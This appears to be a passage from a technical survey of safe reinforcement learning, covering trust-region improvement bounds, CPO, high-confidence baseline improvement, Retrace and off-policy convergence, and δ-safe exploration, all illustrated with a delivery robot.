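How far the visited states can shift depends on how far the policy moves. A common measure of both changes is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Pirotta and colleagues prove that the distance between d_π′ and d_π is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the policies' action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so a policy that shifts 1% of its action probability in each state may, at worst, visit almost entirely different states.

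### From mixtures to trust regions

Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* takes only a small step towards the greedy policy. The new policy follows the greedy one with probability α and the old one otherwise. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here Ā is the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any one state. The gain grows with α and the penalty with α², so whenever Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, though it may have to be very small. With γ = 0.99, Ā = 0.1 and ε = 1, the best α is about 0.00025. The agent then departs from its old policy about once in 4,000 steps, and the guaranteed gain is about 0.0013.

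Pirotta and colleagues' *safe policy iteration* uses a tighter bound, which allows larger steps. It can also choose a separate α for each state, so the robot could change its policy a lot in corridors where the advantage is clear and very little elsewhere. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement and stops when it can't guarantee any.

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since each update adds another policy to the mix. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies that choose actions with probabilities. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of p log(p/q). Their bound is

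J(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C · D_max, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where D_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action. Monotonic improvement follows directly. The right-hand side equals J(π) when π′ = π, so a policy that maximises it scores at least J(π), and the policy's true return is at least as high as its score.

This proof needs exact advantages and the coefficient C, which is 39,600 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Schulman and colleagues concede that a penalty this large would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a *trust region*: it maximises the predicted return over all policies whose KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. For a choice between two equally likely actions, δ = 0.01 allows a move to about 57% and 43%. Limiting the divergence in every state would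 create too many constraints to handle, so TRPO limits the average over visited states. It also estimates everything from samples. Schulman and colleagues claim only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". The bound still motivates new algorithms, including ones for training language models, such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

### What CPO permits

The theory behind TRPO limits the largest divergence, while the algorithm limits the average. Achiam and colleagues closed this gap with a bound in terms of the average distance, and then applied it to costs as well as rewards. Their result for the return is

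J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_π(s, a)] − 2γε/(1 − γ)² · D_avg

Here s is drawn from d_π and a from π′, D_avg is the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over the old policy's states, and ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. Each cost has a matching upper bound.

Their Proposition 1 follows in two moves. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, a standard inequality limits D_avg to √(δ/2). The old policy is itself in the trust region and has an expected advantage of zero, so the best policy in the region has an expected advantage of at least zero. Only the penalty is left:

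J(πₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

This limits how far the return can fall in one update, which is weaker than monotonic improvement. Proposition 2 is the counterpart for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which adds the requirement that the predicted cost stay within the limit d:

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_c/(1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the same quantity as ε, calculated for cost. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 1, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. The table shows how this depends on the discount factor, with ε_c = 1 throughout.

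| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total cost | Permitted overshoot at δ = 0.01 | δ that caps the overshoot at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the bound, once because a worse choice at every step adds up over the whole run, and again because each changed action can alter every later state. The bound is informative only for agents that look a step or two ahead. It is also hard to use as a certificate because ε_c is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited, so nobody can calculate it in practice.

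Achiam and colleagues also describe an update with the full guarantee that the return never falls and that, if the first policy meets the cost limit, every later one does too. The update subtracts a penalty from the predicted return and adds a similar margin to the predicted cost, both based on the distance between the old and new policies. They do not use it, because with γ close to 1 its steps would be too small. The update may even leave the policy unchanged, which still satisfies monotonic improvement. This can happen because, for small steps, the predicted gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the distance, and the penalty may grow faster.

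The version of CPO used in practice drops both margins and relies on the trust region. It treats the return and the cost as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, estimates all three from sampled runs, and shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit and no policy in the trust region would meet it, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also recommend a safety margin, an extra cost equal to a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

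In the CPO experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit through most of training, so its overshoot on these tasks was far below the theoretical maximum. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region controlled the cost less well. When a four-legged robot trained with that method learned to run, at around iteration 350, its cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. On Safety Gym, however, CPO exceeded its cost limits by a wide margin.

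### Why small steps can add up to a large change

After each update, the agent centers a new trust region on the updated policy. Suppose the robot drives fast past an open door with probability 1%, and each update may change that choice by a KL divergence of up to 0.01. About twenty updates in the same direction are enough to raise the probability to 99%. Training often involves hundreds of updates, so a bound on each one hardly limits where the policy ends up.

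Losses can accumulate in the same way, because Proposition 1 bounds each fall in return relative to the previous policy. If every update lowered the return by 0.1%, a thousand updates would remove 63% of it. Proposition 2 instead bounds every overshoot relative to the same limit d, so the permitted excess does not grow with the number of updates, provided that the trust region at each update contains a policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

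The probability of failure also accumulates over updates. If each update improves the policy with probability 95%, and failures are independent, the chance that a hundred updates all succeed is about 0.6%. *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022) deals with this by lowering the allowed failure probability with each update, to δ/(k(k + 1)) at update k. These probabilities never add up to more than δ, however long training lasts, so with δ = 0.05 there is at least a 95% chance that no update lowers the return.

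They also derive a bound that an algorithm can compute. It applies to policies whose return is a smooth function of their parameters, in the sense that the gradient cannot change faster than a known constant L. A step of size α along the exact gradient g then improves the return by at least

α‖g‖² − (L/2)α²‖g‖²

which is positive for every α below 2/L. The agent has only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so the algorithm keeps gathering runs until the error is small compared with the gradient, and then takes a step of 1/(2L). The price is data. As the policy approaches an optimum the gradient shrinks, and each time it halves, the agent needs roughly four times as many runs for one update.

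In a simple control problem with ten-step episodes, the return rose at every stage, as the theory requires. Papini and colleagues relaxed the guarantee for a second test, cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One version allowed the return to drop to 90% of the best level so far, and it never fell below that. But an ordinary algorithm with a fixed batch of 100 runs and no guarantee showed no significant drops either, which they take as a sign that their settings are still too cautious. The proofs cover simple policies with features chosen in advance, and Papini and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

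### Improving on a baseline from fixed data

Sometimes an agent cannot try out intermediate policies. A hospital or factory may have only a log of what its current policy did and want a replacement that is no worse. The comparison is always with the policy that produced the log, called the *baseline*, so small losses cannot build up from one update to the next.

In *high-confidence policy improvement*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, the designer chooses a minimum return J_min, typically that of the baseline, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it found none, and it satisfies

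P(the algorithm returns a policy with J(π) < J_min) ≤ δ

It works in three steps:

1. Use one part of the log to choose a promising candidate policy.
2. On the rest of the log, estimate the candidate's return by *importance sampling*. This multiplies the return of each logged episode by the probability of its actions under the candidate, divided by their probability under the baseline.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound from these weighted returns, and release the candidate only if the bound is at least J_min.

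The split matters because a candidate can look good by chance on the data used to choose it. Importance sampling requires that the baseline had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. The log must also consist of independent episodes from the environment where the new policy will run.

Long episodes are the main practical obstacle. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of twenty logged actions, that episode gets a weight of about a million. Even moderate weights require a lot of data. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds 10, and the log holds 10,000 test episodes. The simplest confidence bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then puts the 95% lower limit 0.12 below the estimate, so the algorithm would reject a candidate that appears to beat the baseline by 0.1. Thomas and colleagues use sharper bounds, as well as approximate ones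 that need less data but lack the strict guarantee.

Laroche and colleagues' method, known as SPIBB, handles thin data differently. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the log. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Elsewhere it is free to choose whatever does best in a model estimated from the log. The guarantee has the form

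P(J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π_b is the baseline and ζ is an allowance for error. A higher threshold N makes the allowance smaller, since the error in the model shrinks with the square root of the count, but it also leaves more of the baseline unchanged. If the robot's log contains only three trips in the goods lift, SPIBB will go on using the lift exactly as often as before.

In both guarantees, the 95% refers to the random draw of the log. With 5% probability the log is misleading, and the resulting policy may then be worse than the baseline in every shift. The SPIBB guarantee also assumes a finite number of states that the agent can count, which excludes camera images because no two are ever quite the same.

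### Learned models and neural networks

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) tries to extend such guarantees to agents that learn from images. Its agent trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and compresses each image into a simpler internal state. An update can go wrong because the world model predicts high rewards in regions that the old policy hardly ever visited, or because the compression merges two states that were equivalent under the old policy but are not under the new one. In one of the paper's examples, a rarely used action earns 2 in a common state and loses 2/ε in a rare state that occurs with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, an agent that cannot tell the two states apart and always takes the action averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

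Their remedy limits the ratio between the new and the old probability of each action to the range from 2 − C to C, for some C between 1 and 2. With finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability, they prove that the return never falls and converges to the best possible. With a world model, they prove that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term:

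ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ))

T is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, K measures how sensitive values are to errors in the state, and D is the largest ratio between new and old action probabilities.

The result requires D < 1/γ, so with γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its old value in one update. With D = 1.005, 1,000-step episodes, perfect transition predictions and an average reward error of only 0.001, ζ is about 300, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. As with CPO, the theorem shows what makes an update risky but provides almost no guarantee at realistic settings.

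The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, does not enforce the range strictly. It uses PPO's objective, which removes the incentive to push action probabilities beyond a chosen range, and adds the model's errors to that objective. PPO's range is usually 10% or 20%, far wider than the theorem allows. Even with this wider range, DeepSPI learned to tell the two critical cells apart in a small maze built around the merged-states problem and reached a return of about 8, while PPO never separated them and reached about 4.8. Across 57 Atari games, DeepSPI also did better overall than both PPO and PPO with the same model errors added in the ordinary way. These results are evidence of better learning, but the experiments did not test whether any single update lowered the return.

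### Guarantees for reward and cost together

CPO's full guarantee assumes that training starts from a policy that already meets the cost limit. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method penalizes any excess over the limits. They prove that, if the penalty is large enough, the total excess never grows, whatever the starting policy. Once the policy complies, its return rises and it doesn't break the limits again. Like their predecessors, they acknowledge that the exact update may take very small steps, and they use a trust region instead. The guarantee is also limited because the excess doesn't have to shrink, so a robot that starts with five collisions per shift could stay at five. However, Sun and colleagues argue that the excess shrinks towards zero in their practical version.

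*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) presents an algorithm designed to raise return and lower risk in the same update. It replaces expected cost with a risk measure between 0 and 1 that is zero only if the policy never violates a constraint. At each update, the algorithm calculates one direction that raises the return and another that lowers the risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then moves along a combination of what remains. Such an update strictly raises the return and strictly lowers the risk for any step size below both 1/(2L_task) and 1/(2L_risk), where L_task and L_risk limit how fast the gradients of the return and the risk can change.

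They also prove that the policy gets close to the minimum risk within a finite number of updates. This is a stronger guarantee than convergence in the limit, but it requires strong assumptions. The agent must know the exact gradients, and the gradient of the risk must stay large wherever the risk is above its minimum, so that learning cannot stall. The minimum is the lowest risk that the chosen class of policies can achieve, which may not be zero. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the learned policy stayed within the constraints from every tested starting state and performed on average 1.05% below the calculated optimum.

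### A rising return can hide rising harm

Several of these methods receive only one signal, the reward. Papini and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward encodes all the danger, so a policy that starts safe and never gets worse will stay safe. This is a strong assumption, because the delivery robot's return can rise at every update while the robot collides with more people and breaks more vases. If the first policy is harmful, monotonic improvement doesn't require later policies to be less harmful.

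Even when the reward penalizes collisions, an update can increase the return and also cause more collisions. Suppose the reward is the number of parcels minus three for each collision. The careful policy from the previous section, with 40 parcels and 0.02 collisions per shift, has a return of 39.94. The hurried one, with 60 parcels and 0.5 collisions, has a return of 58.5. Moving from the first to the second is a large improvement by this measure, but it multiplies collisions by 25. The example supports Ray and colleagues' objection to measuring task performance and safety with a single number, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

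Papini and colleagues suggest that designers could choose the reward so that every policy better than the baseline is safe. In principle, this works for the robot. If no policy can deliver more than 60 parcels, a penalty of 250 parcels per collision ensures that any policy at least as good as the careful one averages no more than 0.1 collisions. But to find that penalty, the designer has to know the maximum number of deliveries. The penalty is also so large that each collision cancels more than four shifts of deliveries. The measured return therefore depends mostly on a few rare collisions, and the agent needs far more data to tell whether an update was an improvement.

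The objection does not apply in the same way to CPO or to the two methods from 2026, which track cost or risk separately. Bounded updates also keep some value despite it. Achiam and colleagues' bound on the change in cost holds for any cost function, including one that nobody has written down. A small enough update therefore also limits how many more vases the robot breaks per shift, even though no signal records them. With commonly used step sizes, that limit is too loose to rely on, and it restarts at every update, so the increases can add up. Keeping the policy close to one fixed reference throughout training avoids that accumulation, and a later section considers this approach as a defence against reward hacking.

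## Why is an algorithm called safe when its value estimates do not diverge?

Most of the guarantees so far rely on value estimates. An agent usually computes an advantage or an expected cost by bootstrapping from its own estimates. Under some conditions, bootstrapping makes the estimates grow without limit, and the agent then chooses actions based on meaningless numbers. Munos and colleagues call an algorithm safe if its estimates converge whatever policy gathered the data, a condition meant to rule out this divergence.

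### How value estimates explode

Besides bootstrapping, divergence requires function approximation and off-policy learning. A function approximator such as a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so correcting one estimate also changes others, whereas a table stores a separate value for each state. In off-policy learning, the agent learns about one policy (the *target* policy, π) from data gathered by another (the *behaviour* policy, μ), as the delivery robot does when it trains on last month's logs. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of all three the "deadly triad".

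Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with a two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. In a version with the delivery robot, the building's computer is down, so every reward is zero and the true value of every state is zero. The robot estimates the value of a state as w times the number of parcels on board, where w is a single adjustable weight. It starts with one parcel, picks up a second, and carries two from then on. Its estimates for the two states are w and 2w, and both are correct if w = 0.

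Now suppose the log contains only the pick-ups, so the robot only ever updates the first state. With step size α, each update is

w ← w + α(0 + γ·2w − w) = w·(1 + α(2γ − 1))

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value, so an initial error of 0.01 grows to 115. The first estimate moves towards the second, but every increase in w raises the second by twice as much as the first.

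If a table stored each estimate separately, the first estimate would move to 0.99 times the second and stop. On-policy data would also fix the problem. An update from the two-parcel state changes w by −4α(1 − γ)w, or −0.04αw, while an update from the one-parcel state changes it by +0.98αw, so about 25 two-parcel updates cancel one one-parcel update. A robot that learns from its own ongoing experience gets enough of these updates because it spends nearly all its time carrying two parcels.

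Many algorithms take the 2w in the update from a *target network*, a frozen copy of the estimates that they refresh from time to time. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that this only slows the divergence. Between refreshes, w moves towards 1.98 times its frozen value, so it can nearly double before the next refresh.

### Four ways to learn from another policy's data

Munos and colleagues introduced an algorithm called Retrace, which learns from sequences of steps. To update the estimate for the first action in a sequence, it adds up the errors at all later steps:

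Q(s₀, a₀) ← Q(s₀, a₀) + α Σ γᵗ (c₁c₂…cₜ) δₜ

δₜ = rₜ + γE_π[Q(sₜ₊₁, ·)] − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here δₜ is the difference between the estimate at step t and the value implied by the next reward and the next estimate. The *trace coefficients* c₁, c₂, … set the weight given to later steps. With large coefficients, a late reward quickly changes the estimates for early actions. But the coefficients should be small if the target policy would hardly ever have taken the logged actions, because what happened after those actions is then poor evidence about that policy.

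Munos and colleagues show that three older algorithms differ from Retrace only in these coefficients. In the table, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, unrelated to the multiplier λ in Lagrangian methods.

| Algorithm | Trace coefficient | Expected update converges for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π(a∣s)/μ(a∣s) | Any two policies | Very high variance |
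| Q(λ) | λ | Policies that are close enough | Fails if they are too far apart |
| Tree backup | λπ(a∣s) | Any two policies | Discards useful data when the policies agree |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π(a∣s)/μ(a∣s)) | Any two policies | Learns more slowly when the policies differ |

As in the previous section, the weakness of importance sampling is that the ratios multiply over long sequences. If the target policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.1, the ratio is 9. Ten such actions in a row multiply to about 3.5 billion, and the behaviour policy produces such a run once in ten billion attempts. Retrace caps each ratio at 1, so the product cannot exceed 1. The problem has returned in training language models, where each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes that the product grows exponentially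 with the length of the text, so practical implementations use the ratio for one token at a time.

Q(λ) leaves out the probabilities altogether. Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections*, proved that it converges to the target policy's values if

λ < (1 − γ)/(γε)

where ε is twice the total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities, in the state where they differ most. It ranges from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, λ must be below about 0.0101, so a step counts for roughly a hundredth as much as the one before and the algorithm hardly looks past the first. Munos and colleagues do not consider Q(λ) safe, because they require convergence for arbitrary target and behaviour policies.

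Tree backup meets that standard but wastes data. If λ = 1 and both policies choose among four actions with equal probability, the data need no correction. Tree backup still multiplies by 0.25 at every step, so it gives the fifth later step a weight of about 0.001, while Retrace gives that step full weight.

### Why Retrace converges

The proof for a fixed target policy shows that the expected update is a *contraction*, meaning that it always shrinks the largest error in the table by at least a fixed factor. It has three steps:

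1. The error in each new estimate is a weighted sum of the errors in the old ones. The weight on action b in a state s is proportional to π(b∣s) − μ(b∣s)c(b).
2. If every coefficient is at most π/μ, none of these weights is negative.
3. The weights add up to 1 − (1 − γ)C, where C is the expected value of 1 + γc₁ + γ²c₁c₂ + … Since C is at least 1, the sum is at most γ.

A weighted sum of the old errors cannot exceed γ times the largest one if the weights are non-negative and total at most γ. With γ = 0.99, each pass is guaranteed to reduce the largest error by only 1%, so cutting it tenfold could take about 230 passes. If all coefficients are 1, C equals 1/(1 − γ), the weights add up to zero, and a single pass removes the whole error. This is why Munos and colleagues want the coefficients to be as large as possible without causing too much variance.

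The second step also explains the failure of Q(λ). A constant λ can exceed π/μ for actions that the target policy rarely takes, which makes some weights negative. Errors of opposite sign can then reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

Munos and colleagues extend the result to learning the best policy. If the target policies become greedy over time and some technical conditions hold, Retrace converges to the optimal values even when the behaviour policy never becomes greedy. They also tested Retrace with a neural network, which the theorem does not cover. It had the best score of the algorithms compared on 30 of 60 Atari games.

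### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a finite number of states and a table with an exact entry for every action in every state. If the agent learns from samples, it must also visit every state and try every action there infinitely often. "Arbitrary" behaviour policies therefore do not include policies that never try some action.

The most important condition is that the value estimates are stored in a table. *Convergent Tree Backup and Retrace with Function Approximation* (2017) gives a counterexample in which Tree Backup and Retrace both diverge with linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state. The two-parcel example suggests that this happens to Retrace because it corrects for which actions the behaviour policy chose but not for how often the agent updates each state. If the log consists of single pick-ups, the Retrace sum has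 only one term, which contains no trace coefficient, so the update is the same one that multiplied w by 1.098.

Some algorithms do converge with linear function approximation. Gradient temporal-difference methods change the update to remove the instability, and *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a fast version converges when it learns from multi-step sequences, if there are finitely many states and actions. Ordinary Q-learning is also more stable than researchers long believed. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, build on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn to show that Q-learning's weights stay bounded on average if the agent chooses actions by a particular randomised rule. But the weights only approach a bounded region, which need not contain the optimal values.

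### Stability with neural networks

Value estimates from neural networks diverge less often than the theory might suggest. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on 57 Atari games under 336 combinations of settings. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates went above 100 in 61% of runs, and many passed a million, but they typically came back down and never became infinite. Agents with impossible estimates tended to play worse.

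*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning converges, even with off-policy data and no target network, if the network is wide enough and two changes are made. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, and the other is a penalty on large weights. Together they control both parts of the instability, one caused by off-policy data and the other by the network's nonlinearity. They also stabilised a classic problem that Leemon Baird designed to make off-policy learning diverge. However, Gallici and colleagues note that the estimates may converge to wrong values.

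Divergence is still a practical problem in larger networks. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained a simulated two-legged robot with value networks 2,048 units wide and updated them four times per step. In 31 of 64 runs, the training error exploded and an automatic check stopped the run. In a paired test, LayerNorm reduced the number of stopped runs from 17 of 32 to none. But it also made the agent perform worse. In the pairs where neither run was stopped, the median return was 85 with LayerNorm and 252 without. Networks of the usual width, 256 units, did not trigger the check in any of 24 shorter runs, even with 16 updates per step.

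Estimates can also be badly wrong while staying bounded. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts when an action earns a reward. Because the network generalises from one state to the next, it also raises its estimate for repeating the action in the next state. That estimate then feeds back into the estimate for the first state. In the idealised case, a reward of r raises the estimate towards a limit of r/(1 − γ). For a single reward of 1 with γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, which is a hundred times too high if no further reward follows.

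### What non-divergence leaves out

Non-divergence is a property of the learner's value estimates, so the definition of Munos and colleagues sets no limit on what the behaviour policy does while it gathers data. The robot could learn the values of a careful policy from the logs of an earlier, reckless robot, and Retrace would still count as "safe" however many people that earlier robot had hit. The convergence proof also conflicts with safe exploration, because it requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, including driving into somebody in an occupied corridor.

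Value estimates can also be accurate for the wrong objective. If the policy that maximizes the robot's reward breaks vases, Retrace converges to the values of that policy. Convergence does not imply monotonic improvement either, because a policy can get worse for a while as its value estimates approach their limit.

### Why other guarantees need stable estimates

A limit on expected cost is of little use if the agent's cost estimates diverge. Suppose the robot uses the two-parcel model to estimate future collisions instead of rewards, and w starts at −0.01. After 100 updates from pick-ups alone, the model predicts about −115 collisions. The robot then appears to be far below its limit of 0.1, and an algorithm that relies on this estimate would let it drive faster. If w started at +0.01, the model would predict about 115 collisions, and the algorithm might stop the robot from moving. Trust-region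 methods have a similar weakness, since a small policy update can still go in the wrong direction if the advantage estimates are wrong.

Reliable off-policy learning can also prevent harm directly, because an agent that learns from existing records has less need to experiment. Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2021) prove in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* that Retrace and related algorithms need roughly four times as much data to halve the error when they store value estimates in a table. Their bounds assume that the policy that produced the records had some chance of taking every action in every state. Medical records, for example, are unlikely to meet this assumption, because doctors avoid treatments they know to be dangerous.

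## Can an agent explore without irreversible mistakes?

Most exploration algorithms come with a proof that the agent will learn to act well. The proof usually assumes ergodicity, which means that the agent can get back from any state it reaches, so it can try everything and still recover. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any useful extent. For example, a delivery robot that falls down a stairwell can't explore the rest of the building.

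Researchers also use "ergodic" in another sense, for rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average reward over one endless run equals the average over many separate runs. In the paper's example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so an agent that maximises its average per trip takes the direct route until somebody destroys it. A robot on the direct route has an expected lifetime total of 8,910 points, which a robot on the safe route passes on its 112th trip. Neither kind of ergodicity holds here, because the robot's destruction is permanent.

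### Getting home when recalled

Even a careful robot has some chance of an accident, so demanding a certain return would rule out almost every policy. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the designer choose a safety level δ, such as 0.95. The agent starts in a home state s₀ and holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible transition function. It follows an exploration policy until its operators recall it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, for some π_r,

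P(π_r brings the agent from s_T back to s₀) ≥ δ

The probability covers everything the agent is unsure of: the dynamics, chance events on the way out and back, and the recall time. For a helicopter learning to fly, δ = 0.95 means a 95% chance of landing safely when the experiment ends.

Moldovan and Abbeel assume for convenience that a recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, about 95% of recalls come within the first 300 steps, so a plan that is certain to take the robot down the stairwell at step 301 counts as 0.95-safe. Their algorithm would catch this case because it replans after every step, and the plan stops counting as safe as the fall gets closer. But each new plan treats the current state as home and may allow another 5% risk.

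### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three definitions that look more natural and found a counterexample to each.

One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to list the safe states and actions and forbid the rest. But whether an action is safe can depend on how often the agent takes it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of tipping over each time it crosses a wet ramp. A policy that crosses once has a 99% chance of getting home, and one that crosses a hundred times has a 37% chance. Filters like those in the next section, which keep the robot inside a fixed set of states, have to either forbid the ramp or allow any number of crossings.

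δ-safety requires a single return policy that works well across all the transition functions the agent considers possible. Requiring only that some way back exists, whatever the true dynamics are, isn't enough, because the agent may not know which way that is. Suppose a door locks behind the robot, and one of two corridors leads back while the other ends in a stairwell. If the robot doesn't know which is which, it has only a 50% chance of choosing the way back, even though one certainly exists.

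Another mistake is to replace the belief with its average, which can overstate the robot's chance of getting back. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that a door always opens from the far side and a 20% chance that it never does. Its chance of getting back is 80%, because if the door fails once it will fail every time. In the averaged model, the door opens on 80% of attempts, so a robot that keeps trying appears certain to get back.

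### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a known hard problem, into an exploration problem. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. In their construction, the way home passes through one state for each clause, and the agent can leave each state only by choosing an alternative that is true. The agent doesn't know which variables are true. It has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast test for safety would also solve 3SAT quickly.

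Their way round this is a stricter condition. They use the average dynamics p after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty each time the agent takes action a in state s:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the expectation is taken over the agent's belief about P. The penalty is zero where the agent knows the dynamics and negative elsewhere. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that a return probability calculated this way never exceeds the true one. In the door example, each attempt lowers the calculated probability by 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the expected number of attempts under the average model is 1.25. The calculated probability of return is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6, while the true value is 0.8. The calculated chance of failure is thus twice the true one, and Moldovan and Abbeel saw the same factor of two in their own tests.

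The agent first finds the return policy with the best calculated chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the policy that explores the most while keeping the overall chance of return, after penalties, at or above δ. This second stage is a constrained Markov decision process, which linear programming can solve.

The test used a simulated rover and real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty in its height map, measured as entropy, over 15,000 steps.

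| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that used the average dynamics without the penalty did as badly, even with δ set to 0.98. A safety constraint can therefore help an agent explore where traps are common. Among the constrained explorers, though, a stricter constraint reduced learning. The rover learned nearly five times as much at δ = 0.70 as at 0.98, but with a far higher permitted risk of never getting back.

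### Deliveries are irreversible too

Ray and colleagues, following Martin Pecka and Tomáš Svoboda, object that requiring reversibility also forbids good actions. This objection is serious for the delivery robot, which cannot take back a parcel once it has handed it over. If the home state includes having the parcel on board, every delivery makes home unreachable, so a robot with δ close to 1 cannot deliver its parcels.

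The obvious fix is to define home as "at the dock, whatever is on board". This allows the robot to deliver parcels, but also to break vases and hit people, as long as it can drive back to the dock afterwards. The designer still has to decide which irreversible changes matter, and the definition of δ-safety doesn't help with that. The definition works best where the main danger is losing the agent itself, as with a rover or a helicopter.

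### When an untried action may be paradise or disaster

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent starts with informative beliefs about places it hasn't visited. Without such knowledge, an agent can face a choice that no algorithm handles well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which.

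Suppose an algorithm picks action 1 with probability q. If action 1 leads to disaster, the algorithm fails with probability q, and if action 2 does, it fails with probability 1 − q. One of these numbers is at least a half, so no algorithm can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding disaster. More computation doesn't help, because the only way to find out which action is safe is to act, and the agent can act only once.

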